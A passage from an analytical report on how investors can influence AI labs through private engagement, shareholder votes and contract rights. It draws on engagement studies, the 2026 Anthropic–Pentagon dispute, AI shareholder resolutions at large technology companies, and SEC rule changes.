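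The board in the model gives shareholder value a weight of ω, but it also gets a private benefit, β, from leaving things as they are. It therefore wants the change only if the change would add more than β/ω to the company's value. Suppose the company is worth 100 now and β/ω is 10. Shareholders would welcome a change that raised the value to 105, but the board would reject any change unless it expected the value to rise above 110. The investor knows what the change is worth and the board does not, so an investor who expects 105 is tempted to claim 115. The board understands this and discounts the investor's claims.

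Levit finds that a credible threat of a campaign makes private conversation more effective. The board can avoid the campaign by conceding, and an investor who expects the board to listen has more reason to talk to it first. The threat is more credible when other shareholders are easy to rally and when control is open to challenge, for example because the company has only one class of shares. None of Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta meets the condition on control, and OpenAI's investors do not elect its directors.

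### Persuasion without a threat

Companies also often change course because someone has given them a good reason, without any threat. Levit's board sometimes does this when it believes the change is valuable enough. Suppose the lab learns from the investor that outside testing would win it contracts worth 7. The net cost of the delay then falls from 10 to 3, so a 10% chance of a campaign that would cost 40 is enough to make the lab delay. If the contracts were worth more than 10, the lab would delay the release without any pressure.

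Goodwill gives the lab more to lose by refusing the investor. If refusing would lose the lab 7 in future support, and a campaign remains 10% likely, the lab's total expected loss from refusing is 11, so it concedes.

The objection is right about requests that turn out to benefit the company. But with many safety requests, the company bears the cost of a delay or a lost customer while most of the benefit goes to other people. Even if an investor explains such a request well and is believed, the company may have no financial reason to agree. It might agree because its directors care about the public or, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, have a duty to consider it. The investor then relies on the directors' conscience or legal duty, and has little influence of its own if they disagree.

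Investors can also teach a lab less than they can teach an ordinary company. Levit assumes that the investor knows more than the board about the value of the change. That is plausible when the proposal is to sell a division, but much less so when the question is whether a new model can be misused, since the lab's staff have tested the model and the investor has not. An investor may still know more about its own clients, other companies or the mood among regulators. Levit notes that talk can influence even a fully informed board if it reveals how determined the investor is, but then the influence again depends on the investor's threat.

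Threats can also make managers less willing to talk. Laura Starks, a finance professor who has surveyed institutional investors, says in McCombs School of Business' *The Threat of Exit* that managers are much more willing to talk if they know the investor will not go public and embarrass them. A promise of silence is valuable only if the investor could otherwise speak out, and the investor can make it conditional on progress. An investor who promises permanent discretion in return for a meeting may get the meeting but remove the company's reason to act afterwards.

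### How often private engagement succeeds

The most detailed evidence comes from the files of one large investor with a strong commitment to responsible investment. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015), in *Active ownership*, analysed the investor's engagements with listed American companies from 1999 to 2009. Karakaş (2015), in a summary also titled *Active Ownership*, counts 2,152 engagement sequences, each a series of contacts on one matter, at 613 companies. The researchers counted a sequence as successful when the company made the change the investor had proposed.

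| | All | Environmental and social | Corporate governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 2,152 | 1,252 | 900 |
| Success rate | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Average contacts per sequence | – | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Successful engagements took a median of one year and an average of nearly a year and a half. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. They were also more likely to agree if the investor had succeeded with them before, which suggests that a working relationship helps. Collaboration with other investors also helped, especially on environmental and social matters.

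The companies' shares returned 7.1% more than those of similar-sized companies in the year after a successful engagement began, and the researchers found no market reaction to unsuccessful ones. This helps an investor who wants to tell clients that engagement costs them nothing, but it doesn't show that engagement caused the gain, because a company whose business is improving may find it easier to grant requests.

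The 18% success rate is respectable for such an inexpensive tool, but it probably overstates what the investor achieved, because some of the companies would presumably have made the changes anyway. The files don't show how many. The investor was also unusually committed and chose its own targets. Safety at an AI lab would fall closest to the environmental and social group, where roughly seven in eight attempts failed. Those attempts were at listed companies whose shareholders could vote.

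Surveys cover more investors but reveal less about results. *Behind the Scenes* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2015) surveyed 143 institutions in 2012 and 2013, mostly large ones with long horizons. In the previous five years, 63% had held discussions with a company's management and 45% had talked to directors without management present. Only 16% had filed a shareholder proposal, and 13% had criticised a company in public. The researchers sent about 3,300 invitations, of which about 4.3% were answered, and they acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards activist and long-term investors. Private contact may well be less common across the industry as a whole.

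McCahery and colleagues suggest that these figures are a good sign for private talks. If investors file proposals only after talks fail, few proposals would mean that most talks succeed. But given the low success rate that Dimson and his co-authors found, it is at least as likely that talks usually fail and investors then drop the matter. McCahery and colleagues also point out that proposals rarely pass and campaigns are expensive. The two studies cover different investors, so one cannot settle how to read the other. Levit warns of the same ambiguity. A public campaign is a sign that private talks have failed, but a company that faces none may be responsive, or its investors may have given up.

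Asset managers generally think engagement is improving. In the survey by Tilba and colleagues, 77% said the 2020 Code had made it moderately or very much better, and none said it had made it worse. But they were judging their own work while applying to sign the Code. One interviewee, the global ESG strategy director at a large manager outside the UK, described the danger of having no final resort as "talking and talking with no outcome". Only six of the 18 managers interviewed had ever sold a holding after an escalated engagement.

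Numbers of engagements can also mislead. Another large manager told Tilba and colleagues that it had expanded its engagement list from 250 companies in 2011 to 2,500 in 2021. The large managers in the survey averaged 22 people who spent at least half their time on stewardship. With a team of that size, each person would have more than 100 of the 2,500 companies. A company that receives a campaign letter from such a team can reasonably suspect that hundreds of others have received it too, and that nobody will have time to follow up on its reply.

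Unlike these investors, holders of an unlisted lab's shares can't easily sell them. McCahery and colleagues found that institutions with long holding periods used more kinds of voice, while those that cared more about being able to trade used fewer. The lab's shareholders therefore have a strong motive to talk, but the lab has less reason to worry about what they will do next.

### Who gets a meeting at a lab

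Anthropic named about twenty investors when it announced its $13 billion funding round in September 2025. The investment firm Iconiq led the round, and Fidelity Management & Research and the venture capital firm Lightspeed co-led it. The others included Baillie Gifford, BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, which manage money for pension funds and other clients, as well as Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

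These investors are among the best connected in the world, but their influence at Anthropic varies widely. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that the company had roughly 270 shareholders besides its largest investors by March 2026. She expected the largest to carry more weight than all the rest. Some of the people she interviewed had invested through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold an investment for several people. These investors may never appear on the lab's list of shareholders, and they must rely on whoever runs the vehicle to pass on a complaint.

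Large investors get more attention partly because talking to a lab is expensive for small ones. If a fund owns a thousandth of a lab and persuades it to avoid a costly mistake, the fund pays for all the work and receives a thousandth of the benefit. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and the institutions that McCahery and colleagues surveyed ranked it among the main obstacles to activism. It is worse for a fund that hopes to buy more shares in the next round, since the lab may exclude it for being difficult.

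A stewardship report is one of the few places where an investor's private conversation with a lab might become public. Baillie Gifford and BlackRock had both signed the UK Stewardship Code and the PRI before the September round. But the requirements for UK signatories were unusually lenient in 2026. The Financial Reporting Council's *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026* says that the first reports under the new Code were due from spring, and that existing signatories would keep their status throughout the year as long as they submitted a report in their usual window. The FRC assesses only what the report contains, and signatories choose their own examples.

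An asset manager with thousands of holdings can therefore publish an acceptable report without mentioning a particular lab. The omission would not show that the manager had never raised safety with the lab, and a glowing case study would give only the manager's account of the conversation. The FRC expects signatories to disclose conflicts of interest that affect their stewardship, including those arising from relationships with the companies they hold. A manager's wish to be invited into the next funding round seems a good example of this. A pension fund could ask its manager how it handles that conflict, even if the manager considers its conversations with the lab confidential.

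### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 a dispute with the US Department of Defense put Anthropic's relations with its investors in the news. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the department was pushing four leading AI labs to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes" and was considering cutting ties with Anthropic. Anthropic insisted on ruling out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, a day before the department's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede", as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

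The government retaliated the next day. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth said the designation would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology anywhere in its business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to go beyond defence contracts.

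The military contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or around 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors were worried about the rest of that revenue. Business customers provided about 80% of the total, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), and some of them might leave because they supplied the government or didn't want to annoy it.

Reuters based its account of the investors' talks with Anthropic on seven unnamed sources. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. Iconiq and Lightspeed, which had led the September round, were in contact with Anthropic's executives, and one source said the two firms were also talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. ShareAction's ladder does not include this tactic, since all its steps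 are aimed at the company.

Amazon has almost no votes in Anthropic, so its access plainly did not come from them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon supplied Anthropic with computing power and that Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Despite his access to Amodei, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti's sources.

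According to the reporting, the investors told executives that they supported the company and wanted a solution, which is milder than pressing it to weaken its safeguards. Some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and a person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". These complaints were more about his manner than about the two restrictions. Some investors also thought that he could not be seen to give in, because that would alienate employees and customers who admired his stand.

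Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic and found that their views differed. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but disliked seeing national security argued over in public. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected Anthropic to gain from the dispute and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not. Six investors are too few to represent several hundred, and none of those she named worked for Amazon, Iconiq or Lightspeed. But the interviews do show that the investors had no single request for Amodei to accept or refuse.

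Most of the large backers said nothing in public. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse with the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet. If that is right, they kept quiet to help the company rather than out of indifference.

The investors' warnings fit the arithmetic, except that the harm they warned of would have come from the Pentagon and nervous customers. Neither Reuters nor Mathews reported that any investor had threatened to sell its shares or refuse new money. The investors could tell Amodei how seriously they took the danger to revenue and the expected share listing, but he already had strong reasons to care about both. Giving way would also have compromised the principle and risked his staff's loyalty. In the first week of March, Anthropic was still defending its restrictions and still talking to the Pentagon.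 Amodei told investors that it would keep working towards a solution, but the company needed one anyway, so his answer is weak evidence that they had changed his mind.

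## Votes against directors and shareholder resolutions

Shareholders of a listed company can usually vote every year on the election of directors and any shareholder resolutions. Both kinds of vote belong to the third of ShareAction's five escalation steps. The investors who worried about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could call its chief executive, but they had no such vote.

### How the votes work

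American companies elect directors by plurality or by majority. Under plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win. Most elections have as many candidates as seats, so a single vote in favour can elect a director, and investors who object can only withhold their votes. Under majority voting, a director needs more votes for than against. A sitting director who falls short usually has to offer to resign, but the rest of the board can refuse the offer. Under either rule, opposing a director mostly expresses disapproval. Such disapproval is uncommon, and Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that directors again received strong support in the first half of the year.

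Shareholder resolutions may be advisory, recommending or requesting an action, or binding, such as bylaw amendments that take effect if they pass (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Corporate law leaves the board to run the company, so American shareholders generally cannot order a company to test a model or delay a release. They ask for a report or a policy instead, and the board may decline even if most shareholders vote for it.

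The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, sets the conditions for filing a shareholder resolution in Rule 14a-8. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) traces the rule back to 1942. A shareholder qualifies with $2,000 of voting stock held for three years, $15,000 held for two or $25,000 held for one. The company must then print the resolution in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the meeting, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. One exception covers ordinary business matters. Another lets a company leave out a resolution on a subject that shareholders have voted on in the past five years, if the latest vote was within three years and support fell below a minimum. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more.

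Because of the holding periods, someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026, cannot file a resolution until November 2027. If the company holds its annual meeting in the first half of the year, as most do, the new public investors cannot get a resolution of their own on the ballot before 2028.

An investor can increase its influence by announcing its vote before the meeting. Other shareholders then learn a large holder's position before they decide, and the company has time to respond. The PRI runs a database in which investors post how they intend to vote and why. Shareholders can also campaign through a notice of exempt solicitation, a public filing in which they argue for a vote without collecting anyone's proxy.

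John Chevedden, a frequent filer of governance resolutions, used such a notice against Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft had left his resolution for an independent chairman off the ballot, saying he filed it late. Chevedden disputed this and urged shareholders to vote against Sandra Peterson, who chaired the governance committee, according to Grogan-Fenn (2025), in *Shareholder Setback*. A vote against a director is useful here because the company cannot exclude its own directors from the ballot. Microsoft's shareholders were due to vote on 8 December 2026 on separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, according to the German investor page *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

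### Counting outside support

When founders hold most of the votes, the published result understates how many other shareholders agreed with a resolution. Suppose insiders hold a share *c* of the votes and all oppose the resolution, and suppose insiders and outsiders turn out at the same rate. Outsiders then cast 1 − *c* of the votes. If a fraction *s* of them vote in favour, the published support *h* equals *s* × (1 − *c*). Rearranged, this gives the outside support:

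*s* = *h* / (1 − *c*)

If insiders hold 60% of the votes and all vote against a resolution, a published result of 16% means that 40% of the outside vote (16/40) was in favour. Even if every outsider had voted in favour, the result would have been 40%.

Founders' voting control also makes it harder to resubmit a resolution. The SEC's minimum levels of support are based on all votes cast, including the founders', so a much larger share of outside shareholders must vote in favor at a controlled company than elsewhere to keep a subject on the ballot.

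| Company | Insiders' share of votes | Highest possible result | Outside support needed to refile after one vote | After two | After three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controlling holder | 0% | 100% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Anthropic | At least 50.1% | 49.9% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Alphabet | 52.9% | 47.1% | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| Meta | 60.8% | 39.2% | 13% | 38% | 64% |
| SpaceX | About 84% | 16% | 31% | 94% | Impossible |

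*A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a review by Glass Lewis, one of the two main proxy advisers, reports 31.2% support at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta for 2026 resolutions to give every share one vote, which would have ended the founders' control. By the formula, this equals 66% and 68% of the outside vote, but the founders' votes defeated both resolutions.

The formula also works for director elections, with opposition in place of support. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that every Meta nominee received at least 82% in 2026. If the least popular nominee received exactly 82%, 18% of the votes went against that director. Dividing 18% by 39.2% gives 46% of the outside vote, which is close to a majority.

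Assuming equal turnout can affect the estimate a great deal, because founders nearly always vote and some outsiders don't. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a seller of company-filing data, puts turnout at 91.3% of all votes. If the founders cast all of theirs, they had 57.9% of the votes at the meeting, and outside support for equal voting rises from 66% to 74%. The same analysis estimates 96% support after removing every Class B share, but this also excludes Class B shares owned by people other than the two founders. Brokers also bring some shares to a meeting that they may not vote on disputed items, which further reduces the outside vote. The formula therefore tends to underestimate outside support for resolutions that the founders oppose.

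Companies could settle the matter by publishing vote results by share class. Meta shareholders voted on a resolution to do this in 2026, and Glass Lewis reports that it came close to a majority. That evidently refers to votes by outside holders, since all ten shareholder resolutions failed by wide margins.

### AI resolutions from 2024 to 2026

Shareholders of the large technology companies have voted on AI every year since 2024. The table gives the main results. For Alphabet and Meta, it includes estimates of outside support, calculated with the formula using the founders' 2026 voting shares.

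| Company and year | Request | In favour | Outside support | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Report on use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% | – | Apple published AI principles in June 2024 |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | 35% | – | A similar resolution in 2025 did much worse |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18% | – | Not on the 2025 ballot |
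| Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 9.6%, then 8.75% | – | Not on the 2026 ballot |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on checks against customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | – | Microsoft summarised one investigation in June 2026; investors filed again |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on political and religious bias in generative AI | 0.7% | – | Not on the 2026 ballot |
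| Amazon, 2025 and 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1%, then 18.4% | – | Amazon opposed it again, citing existing reports |
| Alphabet, 2026 | The same climate request | 7.4% | 16% | Alphabet opposed it, citing existing reports |
| Meta, 2026 | The same climate request | 6.9% | 18% | Meta opposed it, citing existing reports |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | Report on risks from AI training data | 12.4%, then 12.3% | 26% | Alphabet may now exclude a third attempt |
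| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | The same data request | 9.9%, then 10.2% | 25%, then 26% | Meta may now exclude a third attempt |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 8% | – |

Grogan-Fenn gives Microsoft's results for 2024, and Microsoft (2025) reported most of the 2025 figures in a regulatory filing. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* gives the result on bias. Glass Lewis gives the results for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but not the estimates of outside support.

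In the uncorrected 2026 results, the climate resolution appears more than twice as popular at Amazon as at Alphabet and Meta. After correction for founders' votes, support was 18% at Amazon, 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta. Investors apparently held much the same view of all three companies, and founders' votes account for most of the difference in the uncorrected results.

Average support for AI resolutions at these three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The resolutions that came back in 2026 received almost the same support as the year before, so much of the latest fall must come from the new ones. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors became less interested. The average also includes 0.001% for a workers' AI council at Amazon, which is so low that it may be a mistake. Glass Lewis observes that investors gave little support to resolutions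 on how boards should organise their oversight of AI. They were more willing to ask for information.

AI resolutions fail, as most shareholder resolutions do. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only about 7% of the shareholder resolutions put to a vote in 2026 won a majority. No environmental resolution did so in 2025 or 2026. Filers usually hope that a large minority vote will embarrass the board into acting.

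Votes and concessions at Microsoft offer mixed evidence for that hope. In December 2023, 21.2% of votes supported a resolution requesting a report on AI misinformation, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report the following May, but it had promised an annual report of that kind in July 2023, five months before the vote. Open MIC, a group that helps shareholders press technology and media companies, acknowledged that the report improved transparency but found that it did not assess the risks the resolution named. The investors filed again and received 18% of votes.

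The resolution on customers' misuse was supported by a stronger news story. After an earlier review missed the problem, Microsoft found that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud service. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers complain that Microsoft opened the second review only after journalists reported the misuse, and that the summary it published in June 2026 left out its methods and specific findings. The vote came after the discovery, so it cannot have prompted the review, though it may have encouraged Microsoft to publish the summary.

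Sixty filers with about $80 million of Microsoft stock backed the resolution in 2025. In 2026 only 56 backed it, but they held more than $300 million. Even that is a tiny fraction of Microsoft's stock, so the filers still depended on the big asset managers' votes at the December meeting.

### The Apple vote

The resolution at Apple won more support than any other in the table. The pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, asked for a report on how Apple used AI in its business and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. In its supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, the trust focused on work. It warned of biased hiring and mass layoffs, and argued that companies should not train AI on performers' voices and likenesses without consent and payment. It also mentioned privacy and fake election videos.

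Apple had asked the SEC's staff to let it exclude the resolution, arguing that it concerned ordinary business. The staff refused in January 2024, and Apple then advised shareholders to vote against the resolution.

Two large British managers, Legal & General Investment Management and Abrdn, announced beforehand that they would support the resolution, as City AM's *Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency* reported. Candriam, a European manager, posted its reasons in the PRI's database. It thought Apple's existing policies covered most of the social issues in general terms but did not address the particular harm AI could do, and noted that some competitors had already made commitments.

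The two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, recommended voting in favour. According to FTI Consulting, they argued that a report would help shareholders judge the risks without burdening Apple much. Their agreement probably mattered more than any single investor's announcement, because most large institutions read recommendations from one or both advisers before voting.

At the meeting in February 2024, the resolution received 37.5% of the vote. Supporters included Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and Legal & General. Sustainable Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* lists them as Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders. Apple has one vote per share and no controlling holder, so the figure does not need adjusting for unequal voting power.

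Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told the meeting that Apple would disclose more about its plans for generative AI later in the year. The British investment manager Rathbones, which had voted for the resolution, called this "one good sign" in its case study *Apple*. In June, Apple announced AI features called Apple Intelligence and published four principles for developing them. The principles committed Apple to giving users helpful tools, representing users fairly, designing with care and protecting privacy.

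The vote may have contributed to Apple's decision to publish guidelines four months later. Management knew that a good part of the shareholder base wanted them, and a company preparing a major AI launch would not have wanted to face the same resolution, with more support, the following year.

But Cook had already told financial analysts on 1 February, four weeks before the meeting, that Apple would share details of its AI work later in the year. His promise to shareholders largely repeated this. Apple also had commercial reasons to publish principles when it launched the product, since it was asking people to trust AI with their messages and photographs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, so Apple was behind its competitors.

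The content of the principles also suggests that the vote did not drive Apple's decision to publish them. They dealt with the products Apple was about to sell and did not report on AI inside the business, including hiring and jobs, which the union trust had mainly asked about. The vote probably made Apple somewhat more willing to put principles in writing, but Apple would probably have published something similar without it.

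### Changes to the filing rules

Apple's shareholders got to vote partly because SEC staff refused to give Apple a no-action letter. For decades, companies that wanted to leave out a resolution asked the staff for such a letter, which said that the staff would not recommend enforcement if they did so. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging almost all of these requests, though a company could still obtain a letter by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The staff stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC, but the staff does not respond.

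In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve resolutions from its ballot. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026, after the staff withdrew from the process, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

Investors can sue a company that excludes their resolution. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts six lawsuits over exclusions in the 2026 season, after 50 years with hardly any. Three ended in settlements, and AT&T agreed to restore a resolution soon after several New York pension funds sued. Suing is practical for a large public pension fund but not for someone with $2,000 of stock. The law firm also reports that the number of resolutions filed fell by 19% to 627, and that social resolutions fell by a third. It found no sign that companies in general had become reckless about exclusions.

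The SEC has proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), published on 16 September, the agency argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should decide what goes on the ballot. The public comment period ended on 20 November, and the rule remains in force. A&O Shearman does not expect the change to affect meetings in 2027. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers approval likely because Republican appointees hold all the seats on the commission, but expects strong opposition and possibly lawsuits.

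Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a resolution at a meeting where state law and the bylaws allowed it. But the company would no longer have to include it in its own materials, as Mondaq's *The SEC’s Rule 14a-8 And Proxy Proposals* (2026) explains, so the filer might have to pay to contact other shareholders. The SEC would also let the company vote the proxies it had collected on such a resolution, unless the shareholders who gave them ticked a box to prevent it. A companion proposal would end the notices of exempt solicitation that Chevedden and the Microsoft filers used. Investors who bought Anthropic shares at its listing become eligible to file in November 2027, by which time the rule may be gone.

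Companies can keep the old process voluntarily. Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. A board can withdraw this protection, so shareholders may want it written into the bylaws.

Texas, SpaceX's home state, lets listed companies restrict shareholder resolutions to investors who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the company. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*, a Reuters report from before the June listing, said these thresholds would apply at SpaceX. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, a 3% stake would cost more than $50 billion, so in practice investors would qualify through the $1 million threshold, which a pension fund can meet easily but most individuals cannot.

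SpaceX's bylaws may go further. In *More Cos. Will Copy SpaceX's Shareholder Proposal Opt-Out*, Manesh (2026) wrote after the listing that the company had "opted out of the shareholder proposal", and he predicts in the title that others will do the same. If the opt-out stands, outside shareholders can still vote on some directors and on matters the board brings to them, but wealth alone will not get a resolution onto the ballot. Shareholders of Exxon Mobil and Dell have also approved moves to Texas, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). The firm expects most further moves to involve companies with Texan connections or large insider holdings.

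### Votes at listed backers

A pension fund with no shares in OpenAI almost certainly owns some Microsoft shares, so it may hope to influence the lab through Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon seem like better targets for this approach than Alphabet because their founders don't hold most of the votes.

The resolutions that mention a lab have mostly concerned the backer's own conduct. The 2023 misinformation resolution at Microsoft mentioned the company's reported investment of more than $13 billion in OpenAI (GeekWire, *Nirvana’s Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*), but the filers asked Microsoft to assess its own role in spreading false information. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, also raised the OpenAI relationship in *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025), but its resolution concerned the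 data behind Microsoft's own AI products.

Such requests can affect a lab indirectly. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and Amazon sells Anthropic's. The 2025 resolution on misuse, whose text appears in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, covered Microsoft's AI and cloud products and was not limited to models Microsoft had built itself. If Microsoft responded by refusing certain customers or demanding more evidence of testing before it sold a model, this would affect OpenAI as a supplier. Microsoft's board could make those decisions without any rights over OpenAI's board.

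A request about the stake itself is harder to carry out. Suppose 60% of Microsoft's shareholders voted for the company to press OpenAI to have outsiders test each model before release. The vote would be advisory, so Microsoft's directors could refuse. Even if they agreed, they would have no directors on OpenAI's board to instruct. Microsoft could raise the matter privately with OpenAI's management and perhaps mention future business, but the shareholders would not take part in that conversation.

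Microsoft's shareholders would first have to get the resolution onto the ballot. Microsoft could argue that managing one investment is ordinary business, and the SEC's staff would no longer decide whether that argument was right. Amazon's shareholders would face the same difficulties with a request about Anthropic.

Shareholders can more usefully ask a backer for things its own board controls. They could ask Microsoft to publish which consent and information rights it holds at OpenAI, who on its board oversees the stake, and what evidence of safety it requires before selling a new OpenAI model. Except for any terms it had agreed to keep confidential, Microsoft could publish all of this without OpenAI changing anything. Shareholders would also learn whether Microsoft had contractual powers worth asking it to use.

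## Contract and statutory rights in a private company

Investors in a private company get most of their powers from contracts they negotiate when they buy their shares. State law adds a few more, and for OpenAI and Anthropic that is Delaware law.

American venture funds usually base these contracts on model documents published by their trade body, the National Venture Capital Association. Lawyers fill in the blanks and negotiate the rest. The table covers those standard terms and Delaware law, but a particular lab may have agreed to different terms.

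| Right | Who usually holds it | Threshold | Use over a safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective provision | Preferred shareholders as a group | Negotiated, often a majority of the preferred shares | Only if the contract names the action; standard lists are mostly financial |
| Class vote | Each class of stock, even one without ordinary votes | Usually a majority of the class | Only if a charter amendment harms the class's own rights |
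| Written consent | Whoever could win a vote at a meeting | Usually a majority of all votes | Yes, on anything shareholders can decide |
| Board seat | The lead investor in a funding round | Negotiated | Yes |
| Observer seat | Other large investors | Negotiated | Can raise it but cannot vote |
| Contractual information rights | "Major investors" | A negotiated number of shares | Rarely; mostly accounts and budgets |
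| Inspection of records | Any shareholder | One share | Yes, if it bears on the holder's interest as a shareholder |
| Public benefit suit | Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | 2% of shares, or $2 million of stock if that is less and the company is listed | Yes, but courts defer to directors |

### Vetoes and votes without a meeting

A protective provision requires a company to get the consent of a class of investors before it takes a named action. Under the model documents, preferred shareholders can block a sale of the company, a charter change that harms them, new shares that rank above theirs, and borrowing beyond an agreed amount. A director chosen by the investors must approve some other decisions, such as dismissing senior executives, entering a new line of business and selling important technology. Neither list covers releasing a dangerous product.

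A veto lets investors block a company's action but not compel one, so an investor who wants more safety testing would have to use the veto to bargain. Suppose a fund owns 6% of a lab's preferred shares, and the lab needs consent from holders of a majority of those shares to issue new shares that rank above them. The fund could ask other holders to withhold consent until the lab agrees to outside testing, but holders of at least another 44% would have to join it. Withholding consent would also delay funding on which their own investments may depend.

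The standard lists reflect habit, and the law allows other terms. The model documents already include promises to adopt an anti-harassment policy and basic cybersecurity measures. In 2024 Delaware also made vetoes easier to grant. After a court struck down an agreement that gave the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, a veto over most board decisions, the legislature let companies give shareholders such powers by contract, without writing them into the charter. A lab could now promise a single pension fund that it would not release a model before outsiders had tested it.

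Lenders already negotiate terms that go beyond repayment. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reports that in 2024 Alcentra, a private credit manager, negotiated more demanding environmental and staff targets into an advertising company's loan. The interest margin can change with the company's results. A lab would have to want the money badly to accept similar terms on safety. This fits the FRC's view that investors in private assets may have the most influence before they invest.

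Delaware law gives each class of stock, including non-voting stock, a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its powers, preferences or special rights. Amazon owns 33.9% of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares and Google owns 31.6%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Together they hold 65.5% of the class, enough to block such an amendment, though neither could do so alone.

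Delaware's courts read the right to a class vote narrowly. In 2024 the state's supreme court ruled against holders of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap who wanted a class vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. The court held that the right to sue was not a special feature of their class. Amazon and Google would probably lose for the same reason if they claimed a class vote on a change to Anthropic's public purpose. Most changes in safety practice don't need a charter amendment.

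Written consent lets shareholders act without a meeting. Unless the charter forbids it, holders with enough votes to approve something at a meeting can approve it by signing a document, and they notify the other shareholders afterwards. Private companies do much of their shareholder business this way. A majority could use written consent to replace directors within a day, for safety or any other reason, but the speed doesn't help investors without a majority.

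Investors can sometimes form a voting majority by contract, since the Delaware Code lets shareholders agree in writing how they will vote. Insiders can do the same. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two irrevocable proxies give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote shares held by charities.

### Board seats and observers

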